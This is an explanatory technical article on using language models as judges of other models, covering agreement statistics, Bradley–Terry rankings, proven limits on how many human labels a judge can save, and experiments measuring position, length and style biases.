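# How reliably language-model judges agree with people, and when a stronger judge ranks systems more accurately

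## How a language model judges other models, and the three assumptions behind it

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. Developers use judges mostly for open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel article or explaining inflation to a child, which can have many good answers and have no answer key. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when a good answer can use almost entirely different words. Human raters handle these tasks better, but they are slow and expensive. To rank several models, developers therefore often have a judge decide thousands of individual cases and then combine the decisions.

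Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice of using a language model to judge other models "LLM-as-a-judge" and were the first to test it systematically. Trusting the resulting rankings requires three assumptions: that the judge is neutral, that its verdicts agree with human judgment, and that a more capable judge ranks systems more accurately.

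### From a prompt to a ranking

Suppose a developer wants to rank ten systems on 500 questions, where a system is any model or configuration under review. Every system answers every question. The judge then receives a prompt containing one question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues published instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the order or length of the answers influence its choice. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. A script extracts the code, and each such decision is called a verdict.

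Judges sometimes change their verdict when the two answers swap places. To counter this position bias, careful developers run each pair twice, once in each order. Under the stricter of two rules that Zheng and colleagues proposed, a system wins only if the judge picks it both times, and a split counts as a tie. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, applied the routine to 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers also use it beyond text. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) describes a judge that compares slides, web pages and videos after software has turned them into page images, screenshots and sampled frames.

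Judging every pair of systems in both orders takes m × n × (n − 1) verdicts for m questions and n systems, according to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. Ten systems and 500 questions would need 45,000 verdicts. Some benchmarks reduce the number by comparing each system only with one fixed reference system. If that reference is an eleventh model, the same example needs 10,000 verdicts, still judging both orders.

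The verdicts now have to become a ranking. The simplest method is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system won, often with ties counting as half a win. This is fair only if all systems faced the same opponents. A plain average treats every win alike, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, so a system that happened to meet weak opponents looks stronger than it is. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system one strength score and assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If system X has strength x and system Y has strength y, then

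P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring system a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely, and sorting the systems by score gives the ranking. The model can also rank two systems that were never compared directly. If X leads Y by 1 and Y leads Z by 1, then X leads Z by 2 and should beat it 88% of the time.

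Singh and colleagues list the conditions for that convenience. The comparisons must be a fair sample, and they must link all the systems directly or through intermediaries. Strength must also be transitive, which rules out a rock-paper-scissors pattern among three systems. Even when these conditions hold, chance can decide the order of closely ranked systems. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

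Chatbot Arena first used Elo, the chess rating, but switched to Bradley–Terry because it is better for statistical estimation (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Elo scores also depend on the order of the results, which makes little sense for models that do not change between matches. The choice of formula matters much less when every pair of systems is compared on every question. Gao and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry scores and plain win rates then produced mostly the same ranking.

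### Pairwise choice, absolute score and reference answer

A judge can also give a single answer an absolute score, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version, and the developer then averages the scores over all questions. In the example above, this takes only 5,000 verdicts, and there is no answer order to swap. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) argues that absolute scoring suits tasks such as rubric-based grading and feedback to students, because each answer needs its own mark.

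Absolute scoring can miss differences in quality, because a judge may give two unequal answers the same score, such as an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when a developer replaces the judge. Which format ranks systems better seems to depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues compared the two formats using the same number of calls and found that absolute scoring was slightly better for strong judges, while pairwise comparison was much better for weaker ones.

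Either format can include a reference answer, a correct or expert-written solution that the judge sees next to the answer under review. Zheng and colleagues tried a variant of this because wrong answers in the prompt misled GPT-4 into misgrading elementary maths problems that it could solve when given them separately. They had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, and giving it a solution that it had worked out separately cut it to 3.

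Twenty cases is a small sample, and the judge wrote the "reference" itself, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored answers individually from 1 to 5, and those scores determined which of two answers counted as better. Adding a reference to the prompt raised their average agreement with human labels from 67.8% to 73.6%.

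### The study behind the 80% figure

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories from writing to maths, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. A second test used 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, which the group had just launched.

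The method became popular because GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude comparisons with a tie, which removes more than a third of the data for GPT-4. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, while random guessing would reach 33%.

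GPT-4's small lead over the humans comes partly from how agreement is counted. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that sides with the majority will therefore beat the human figure whenever people are divided. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they give the agreement between single raters and the majority as the ceiling, which was 90% without ties.

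Agreement also varied widely with the gap in quality between the two models. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 70% of comparisons when the models had similar win rates, and on nearly 100% when one model was far better. Many pairs of models in 2023 were unevenly matched, so the average agreement rate is a poor guide to how a judge will do on two versions of the same model, a comparison developers often need.

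### Percent agreement, kappa and tau

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but it includes agreement by luck. Suppose two raters each mark about 82% of answers as acceptable, without reading them. They will coincide on roughly 70% of items. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

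If a judge agrees with a human on 85% of items and chance alone would give 70% agreement, kappa is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5, meaning the judge achieves half of the possible improvement over chance. If chance alone would give 50%, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.7.

A raw agreement percentage means little without the chance rate and the treatment of ties. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. The raw percentage excludes pairs that people called ties, so some of the drop probably comes from ties rather than chance. Zheng and colleagues' figure with ties included, 66% against a chance rate of 33%, gives nearly the same kappa.

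Kappa compares verdicts. To compare two whole rankings, researchers mostly use Kendall's tau or Spearman's rank correlation, which is calculated from positions in the list. Tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings order alike minus the share that they order oppositely. Four systems form six pairs. If a judge's ranking differs from the human one only by a swap of two neighbours, five pairs match and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. Tau does not reflect how far apart two neighbours are in quality, so swapping two near-equals lowers tau as much as swapping two neighbours with a real gap between them.

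A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, because a ranking depends on which system the judge's errors favour as well as how many errors there are. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60 cases out of 100, and a judge gets three verdicts in ten wrong at random. It will choose X in about 54 cases (42 of the 60 plus 12 of the 40). The judge agrees with people on only 70% of single verdicts, yet it still ranks X first, and with enough questions it will do so reliably. Now suppose people prefer X in 55 cases out of 100, and a more accurate judge makes only ten errors, all in favour of Y. X ends with 45 wins and Y with 55, so the judge puts the wrong system first despite agreeing with people 90% of the time. This kind of failure is general enough to be stated as a theorem.

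The gap also appears in real data. One of Han and Kim's judges had a kappa of only 0.30 with human votes but a tau of 0.89, which means it put just two of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. The kappa matters to someone who uses verdicts one at a time, for instance to filter out bad answers, while the tau matters to someone choosing between systems.

### What each assumption claims, and what would count against it

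Developers seldom state their assumptions. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) observes that they commonly treat the judge as perfectly accurate. Their error bars cover only the error from sampling the questions, so adding more questions shrinks the bars even if the judge is wrong in the same direction every time.

Neutrality means that a judge's errors do not depend on features unrelated to quality, or on which system wrote the answer. A neutral judge can still be wrong, as it would be if it picked winners by coin flip. It can also be lenient, as long as it is equally lenient to every system. If two systems deserve averages of 7.0 and 6.8 and the judge adds half a point to both, their order stays the same. If it adds 0.1 to the better system and 0.5 to the other, the order flips. The judge bias is the gap between the average score a judge gives a system and the system's true average, and it can distort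 a ranking when it differs between systems. It would be evidence against neutrality if a verdict changed when an experimenter altered only the order, length or style of the answers, or if a judge rated its own answers, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants.

A judge's verdicts track human judgment if, on the same items, the judge matches a person about as often as a second person would. A kappa near zero, or one well below the kappa between two humans, would count against this assumption. Agreement is also only as good as the human labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues this point using measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with whether a score captures what it is supposed to. The paper examines four related assumptions: that judges can stand in for human raters, that they are capable evaluators,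 that they scale, and that they save money.

They object to the first of these because researchers validate judges almost entirely by correlation with human scores, which themselves come from vague and inconsistent instructions. Their example is SummEval, a collection of human ratings of text summaries. The original raters assessed five summaries side by side and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies checked judges against those ratings but used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or pairwise choices, and sometimes defined fluency differently or not at all. Both high and low correlations are hard to interpret under these conditions.

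Agreement with people can also conflict with neutrality. If human voters prefer longer answers just because they are longer, a judge that matches their preferences will too.

People often choose the strongest available model as judge because of the assumption about capability. It holds that, with the same questions, answers, prompt and method of aggregation, a judge with greater general ability produces a ranking closer to the one that human votes or known correct answers would give. This can be tested with a capability ladder, a set of judges that differ mainly in size or general ability and that all judge the same items. If tau stayed flat or fell towards the top of the ladder, that would count against the assumption. Rising agreement on single verdicts would not be enough to confirm it, since the extra correct verdicts may all concern pairs of systems whose order was already clear.

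## What can be proved about judge accuracy and correct rankings

Proofs can show what a given level of judge accuracy guarantees, but not how accurate a particular judge is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives several such guarantees for the simplest kind of verdict, a 1 or a 0. A 1 can mean that an answer is correct, safe, or better than another system's answer. Each answer also has a true score of 1 or 0, taken from the source the developer trusts most, such as an answer key or an expert.

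### Judge bias in three numbers

Three numbers describe how a judge treats a system:

- b, the true score, is the share of the system's answers that deserve a 1.
- p, the true positive rate, is the share of those good answers that the judge marks 1.
- q, the true negative rate, is the share of the bad answers that the judge marks 0.

The judge passes a share p of the good answers and a share 1 − q of the bad ones, so the system's average score from the judge is bp + (1 − b)(1 − q). Subtracting the true score b leaves the judge bias:

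judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first part is the share of answers that were bad but passed, and the second is the share that were good but failed. An equal bias for every system leaves the order intact, but p and q can differ from one system to the next. Suppose system B is better than system A, and the judge agrees with the true scores about 90% of the time on both:

| | System A | System B |
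|---|---|---|
| True score (b) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| True positive rate (p) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| True negative rate (q) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Agreement with true scores | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Judge bias | +0.020 | −0.027 |
| Score from the judge | 0.820 | 0.813 |

Out of 1,000 answers from A, the judge passes 60 bad ones and fails 40 good ones, a net gain of 20 for A. Out of 1,000 from B, it passes 40 bad ones and fails 67 good ones, a net loss of 27. These errors shift the comparison by 47 answers in A's favor, which is more than B's true lead of 40, so the judge wrongly ranks A first, and adding questions makes that result more certain.

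Uneven bias can leave the order unchanged. If the judge had A's error rates on both systems, B would score 0.846 and A 0.820. The judge's score equals (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b, which rises with b when p + q is more than 1, that is, when the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. A judge with the same p and q for every system therefore understates the gaps but gets the order right. Rankings go wrong when the error rates depend on the system, which the neutrality assumption rules out.

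This is why even an inaccurate judge can rank well. Dorner and colleagues built an artificial judge for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The judge gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. Each model was scored by how often its answers matched the judge's, and the resulting ranking was almost perfect. With four options per question, p is 0.60 and q is about 0.87 for every model, which roughly halves each gap between models' scores without changing which model is ahead.

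### When the judge is weaker than the systems

Real judges seldom err at random. Dorner and colleagues' first proposition covers a judge that answers the questions itself and marks other systems' answers correct when they match its own. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, the judge might answer questions 1 to 6 correctly, system A 1 to 7, and system B 1 to 9.

A matches the judge on questions 1 to 6, where both are right, and on 8 to 10, where both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. A therefore scores 9 out of 10. B matches on questions 1 to 6 and 10, so it scores 7. A perfect system would score 6. A system loses a point on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so better systems score lower. The proposition generalizes this example. If each question has two possible answers and several systems are right wherever the judge is right,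 the judge exactly reverses their order.

Real models meet the first condition only roughly. Dorner and colleagues justify the condition with earlier research on classifiers, which found that the better of two classifiers is usually right on most of the items that the worse one gets right. They also tried real answers to MMLU, where two models can be wrong in different ways. Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the ten best models on the public leaderboard HELM as of July 2024. Its answers changed the ranking heavily but did not fully reverse it.

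The proposition is less worrying when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a judge may spot a mistake in a proof it could not have written. Giving the judge a reference answer has a similar effect.

### What an agreement rate guarantees

Developers often know only the rate r at which their judge agrees with trusted labels, so the judge is wrong about a share 1 − r of the answers. A system's score is too high by 1 − r if the judge errs only by passing bad answers, and too low by the same amount if it errs only by failing good ones. A judge could make only the first kind of error on a weaker system and only the second kind on a stronger one. Dorner and colleagues' second proposition is therefore that, without further assumptions, two systems are sure to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

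At 90% agreement, the required gap is 20 percentage points. A judge with this agreement could give system A 0.90 and system B 0.74, even though B is better. At 85%, the main reported figure for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the required gap is 30 points. Leading systems often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their ranking would require more than 99% agreement on every system. The bound is a little too strict near the top of the scale, because a judge cannot overrate a system with a true score of 0.95 by more than 0.05.

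This worst case requires a judge whose errors all raise the weaker system's score or lower the stronger one's. Only tests against known answers can show how close real judges come to that. A developer cannot rule it out from the agreement rate alone, and needs to know the judge's bias on each system. If that bias is always smaller than half the smallest gap between any two systems, the judge will rank them correctly given enough questions. For systems at least 4 points apart, that means a bias below 2 points.

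### Correcting many verdicts with a few human labels

A developer can estimate the bias by having people label a small random sample of the answers. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses that estimate to correct the judge's average:

corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge has marked thousands of answers from system B and passed 81.3% of them. People and the judge then both mark another 200 answers. People pass 168 and the judge passes 162, so the judge was too harsh by 6 in 200, or 0.03. The corrected score is 0.813 + 0.03 = 0.843, close to the true 0.84. The method works for any judge, however biased, because the judge's average error appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out.

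The corrected score is right on average, but it still varies with the luck of the sample. With N unlabelled and n labelled answers, its variance, the usual measure of that luck, is

variance = Var(verdict) / N + Var(human label − verdict) / n

Verdicts are cheap, so the developer can make N very large, and the first part almost disappears. The second part shrinks only with more human labels. If the judge is poor, the second part can exceed the variance of the human labels alone, in which case the developer would have done better to ignore the judge.

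A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Here the judge is used only to show whether the labelled sample was easier or harder than the rest. In the example, the judge passed 81.3% of the unlabelled answers and 81.0% of the labelled ones, so the sample was slightly harder and the estimate rises slightly from the human average of 0.84. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels.

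The best weight also determines how many labels the judge can save. With an almost unlimited supply of verdicts, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(label) − 2λ × Cov(label, verdict) + λ² × Var(verdict)] / n

This is smallest when λ equals Cov(label, verdict) / Var(verdict). Putting that value in leaves

Var(label) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Human labels alone would have a variance of Var(label) / n. The judge therefore makes n labels as useful as n / (1 − ρ²) labels, and no number of extra verdicts can raise that figure. For system B, ρ is about 0.63, so 200 labels do the work of about 330. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth about 267, and a correlation of 0.9 about 1,050.

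Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using the same data has a lower variance than the tuned method. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a different approach and found that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, the tuned method is as precise as the most efficient estimator possible.

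### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Judges would be most useful for evaluating new systems that may be better than any existing model, because good human labels are hardest to get for those systems. But this is also where judges least reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at best halve the number of expert labels needed, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 still needs at least 500.

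To see where the limit comes from, suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 answers and the judge makes 10 errors. In the best case, the judge fails all 10 bad answers and wrongly fails 10 good ones. The 80 answers it passes are then all good, so people learn nothing by checking them. Each of the 20 answers it fails is equally likely to be good or bad until a person labels it, which gives a variance of 0.25. Since these are one-fifth of all answers, the overall variance per label is 0.05. Without the judge it would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so each human label is worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels collected without the judge. If the system and the judge are each right a share x of the time, the best possible factor is 2x, which approaches 2 only as both approach perfect accuracy.

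Most arrangements of errors are worse than this. A judge could pass 90% of the answers at random. Its average would be exactly right and it would agree with the true scores 82% of the time, but its verdicts would contain no information about which answers are good, so it would not reduce the number of labels needed. The developer could not use the lack of bias either, because confirming that the bias is zero takes as many labels as measuring the system directly.

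The limit also depends on how the judge compares with the system:

| The judge compared with the system | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| Right only where the system is also right (yes-or-no questions) | 112.5 |
| At least as many errors | 200 |
| Half as many errors | 400 |
| A tenth as many errors | 2,000 |

A stronger judge provably raises this ceiling, but the actual saving may still be far below it. On system B, the judge in the earlier example makes about two-thirds as many errors as the system, so the ceiling is about 3, but the actual factor is 1.66.

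The theorem holds only if the labelled answers are a random sample, the final estimate is unbiased, and the method does not use a model of which questions the judge finds hard. Scores must also be 1 or 0. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give a probability, but only for prediction-powered inference. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the system's true score makes sense only if judging the task is about as hard as doing it.

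That last condition limits how far the theorem applies to pairwise comparison. The true score there is a win rate, which is about 0.5 for evenly matched systems, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The factor-two limit then does not apply, and only the correlation, ρ, matters. If the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, ρ is 2r − 1 for an agreement rate of r. At the 70% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found for closely matched models, ρ would be 0.4 and each label would be worth only 1.19 labels. Doubling the value of each label would take about 85% agreement, and 95% agreement would make each label worth more than five.

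### Savings measured on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues then calculated the largest factor by which real models could reduce the number of labels needed. On MMLU, they took models' answers from HELM and used leading models of 2024 as judges, again comparing each system's answers with the judge's own. They derived the factor from the correlation between these verdicts and the real scores. It stayed below 2 except when the leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker system. It was often well below 2, including when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, a case that the theorem does not cover.

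The MT-Bench analysis used the published human votes and GPT-4 verdicts on six models, leaving out ties and follow-up questions. A system's true score was the share of comparisons that it won according to a majority of the experts. Some models came close to a factor of 2, but none reached it. Results were similar on TruthfulQA, another question-answering test, where even the strongest model in the test, judging the weakest, stayed below 2.

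More informative verdicts helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues replaced the plain match or mismatch with the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to the system's answer. This raised the savings throughout and took the factor slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge. The factor stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

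These figures are upper limits that assume unlimited verdicts, so actual savings would be smaller. They also come mostly from judges that grade answers by comparing them with their own, and a judge that reads and checks an answer could do better. Still, the figures are consistent with earlier results. According to Dorner and colleagues, previous attempts to use the method for evaluating models rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than a factor of 1.5, and never by a factor of 2. Chaganty, Mussman and Liang tried an equivalent correction on automatic metrics in 2018, before language-model judges, and gained only about 10%.

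### Extra assumptions that help

Some of these limits disappear if the developer knows more or collects labels differently. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing random selection with a policy that sends an answer to a human more often when the judge is likely to be wrong about it. Each human correction is then weighted by the inverse of the probability of selecting that answer, which keeps the estimate unbiased. This can reach the same precision for far less money if the judge is reliable on easy questions and poor on hard ones, but if its errors are spread evenly, the best policy is random sampling. The developer also needs a good estimate of where the judge errs, which is hard to get at the start.

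Splitting the questions by subject could help for the same reason, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked this in the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. It exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama did.

Records of earlier models are another source of information. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) used them to predict which questions a new model would get right, and then chose the most informative questions to ask. This method matched the precision of random selection with as few as a fifth of the questions. The study did not use a judge, but it shows how much the random-sampling condition matters.

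The theorem is about the score of one system, but a ranking needs only the difference between two systems' scores. If the judge makes the same errors on both systems, part of the error cancels, and Dorner and colleagues show how to choose the weights for a pair of systems together. But a system can then have a different score in each comparison, so the results may not form a consistent ranking.

### Rankings that no number of verdicts can settle

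All these corrections need some human labels or answer keys. Without any, the developer has to make an assumption about the judge's errors, most naturally that they are the same for every system. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* when this assumption is enough to recover the true ranking from verdicts alone.

For scores with two levels, such as right and wrong, a judge that treats all systems alike ranks them correctly, provided that it passes good answers more often than bad ones. As described earlier, a judge with the same p and q for every system shrinks the gaps between systems but keeps their order. The ranking can be recovered even with some self-preference. If each judge treats all systems alike except itself, two judges and at least four systems are enough.

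With three or more levels, the guarantee disappears. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers from each of two systems a score of 1, 2 or 3:

| | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, according to the judge | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2.10 |
| System Y, according to the judge | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.00 |
| System X, if the judge is too harsh | 35 | 15 | 50 | 2.15 |
| System Y, if the judge is too harsh | 10 | 60 | 30 | 2.20 |

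If the judge makes no errors, X is better. But the judge may be too harsh, giving a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2. In that case, 60 of Y's answers deserve a 2, the judge marked 20 of them down, and Y is better. Both explanations produce the same verdicts, and in both the judge treats the two systems alike. Statisticians call such a ranking non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine which system is better.

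Vossler and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of judges. It does not happen with every set of systems. If one system is far ahead, it ranks first under every plausible explanation. They also tested how much the rankings on five benchmarks changed under different assumptions about the judges. Four were fairly stable. The exception was Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level maths problems whose answers judges marked as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Ranking close systems on a scale of 1 to 10 is therefore risky for a developer without human labels, while pass-or-fail marks at least have a guarantee if the judge is even-handed.

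Pairwise verdicts have a similar problem when the judge favours some feature of the answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's apparent strength is its quality plus a bonus for elaborate wording. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1 in apparent strength. The verdicts fit equally well whether the elaborate answer is better by 1 or the two are equally good and the bonus is 1. Across 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every possible size of the bonus fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

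Position bias is easier to separate from quality because the developer can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to wording by giving the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so any preference must come from the wording.

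## Experiments that change order, length or style and leave quality alone

In most experiments on judge bias, researchers change one feature that has nothing to do with quality, run the judge again and count the verdicts that change. This often requires no human labels. For example, swapping the order of two answers cannot change which one is better, so a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in at least one of the runs.

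Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, turned the design into a set of tests called CALM. They also sent each prompt a second time unchanged, because judges sometimes change a verdict for no visible reason. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran most of these tests on newer judges and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on plain repetition from the share that changed when the prompt was altered. If swapping the answers changes 12% of verdicts and plain repetition changes 4%, only the 8-point difference counts as bias.

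Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a larger test, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For features such as length, formatting and confident tone, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A second model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had made the worse answer the better one. For other biases, the researchers left the answers unchanged and either swapped their order or added a sentence, such as a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. The finished test has 4,504 pairs covering twelve biases. Its main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after these changes. Across 18 judges, this share ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model fine-tuned for judging.

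This measure includes some noise, because Zhou and colleagues did not subtract the verdicts that change when the judge is simply rerun on the same input. Noise alone should correct about as many verdicts as it spoils, so comparing the two counts gives a rough check for bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which clearly indicates bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 and 291, a net loss of about 2% of all verdicts. It could still have larger biases that cancel out, for instance if it rewards one feature and punishes another.

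### Repeating the same prompt

How consistently a judge repeats its own verdicts depends heavily on the task. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two runs. Alpha was between 0.27 and 0.56 on MT-Bench, where even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of comparisons. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on the simpler task of deciding whether a summary is factually consistent with its source.

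*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports far more stable judges. Twelve models judged the same material five times, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. One likely reason is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. These runs used a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness, while Haldar and Hockenmaier left random sampling on in their main runs.

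Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all of the noise in a judge's verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at that setting. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs, but on the other ten pairs about a third of the repeat verdicts conflicted. Noise therefore seems to be concentrated in close calls, which are more common when systems are evenly matched. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two models with almost equal scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, and found that 21% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed in an identical rerun.

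The overall result was stable in both studies, because random errors largely cancel out. Suppose a judge's verdict is effectively a coin toss on 50 of 500 questions. The number of those 50 that a system wins will typically vary by about 3.5 from run to run (the square root of 50 × 0.25), or 0.7 percentage points of its win rate. With 5,000 questions and 500 coin tosses, the variation falls to about 0.2 points. A bias that lowers a system's win rate by two points does so with either number of questions.

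Noise in a small test can still reorder closely ranked systems. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst systems, but about as large as the typical gap between systems next to each other in the ranking.

Developers can reduce noise by taking a majority vote over several runs. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test, a vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. They advise against switching off random sampling because doing so lowered accuracy, but only by at most 0.7 points, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. When ranking systems, it is usually better to use the extra judge calls on new questions, because this also reduces the error from sampling the questions.

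Rerunning a judge does not correct errors caused by the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much each of 25 judges agreed with itself when the same request was reworded and when it was repeated unchanged. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.18 on the task with graded scores and by at most 0.06 on the others.

### When a bias changes the ranking

A bias that affects all systems equally does not change their order, so a length bias matters mainly when some systems write longer answers than others. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 550 of 1,000 questions. The judge agrees with them, except that when they prefer the shorter answer, it picks the longer one a fifth of the time.

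If each system writes the longer answer half the time, regardless of which deserves to win, the bias does little harm. X has the shorter answer in 275 of its 550 deserved wins and loses 55 of those. Y has the shorter answer in 225 of its 450 and loses 45, so X ends with 540 wins and stays first. But if Y always writes the longer answer, the same bias makes X lose 110 wins and gain none, so X ends with 440 and the judge ranks Y first.

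Position bias works the same way. It behaves like noise if a developer puts each system first in a random half of its comparisons, but if the new model is always answer A, the bias consistently helps or consistently harms that model.

### Answer order

Recent estimates of position bias range from almost nothing to half of all verdicts. At the low end, Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of at most 6 points for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same test gave 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, also found almost no position bias in five judges from 2024 and 2025. For each judge, the share of verdicts for the first answer exceeded the share for the second by no more than 0.04.

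In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Swapping the order of the summaries flipped 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. These rates are at the high end of those reported.

Differences in design explain much of the gap. Soumik gave the judge two identical answers and allowed a tie, so the judge only had to notice that the texts matched. Zarei and colleagues used different summaries of similar quality and length, and the judge had to pick a winner. Position can affect the choice most when the judge has little else to go on. Zarei and colleagues also used older judges than those in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 group.

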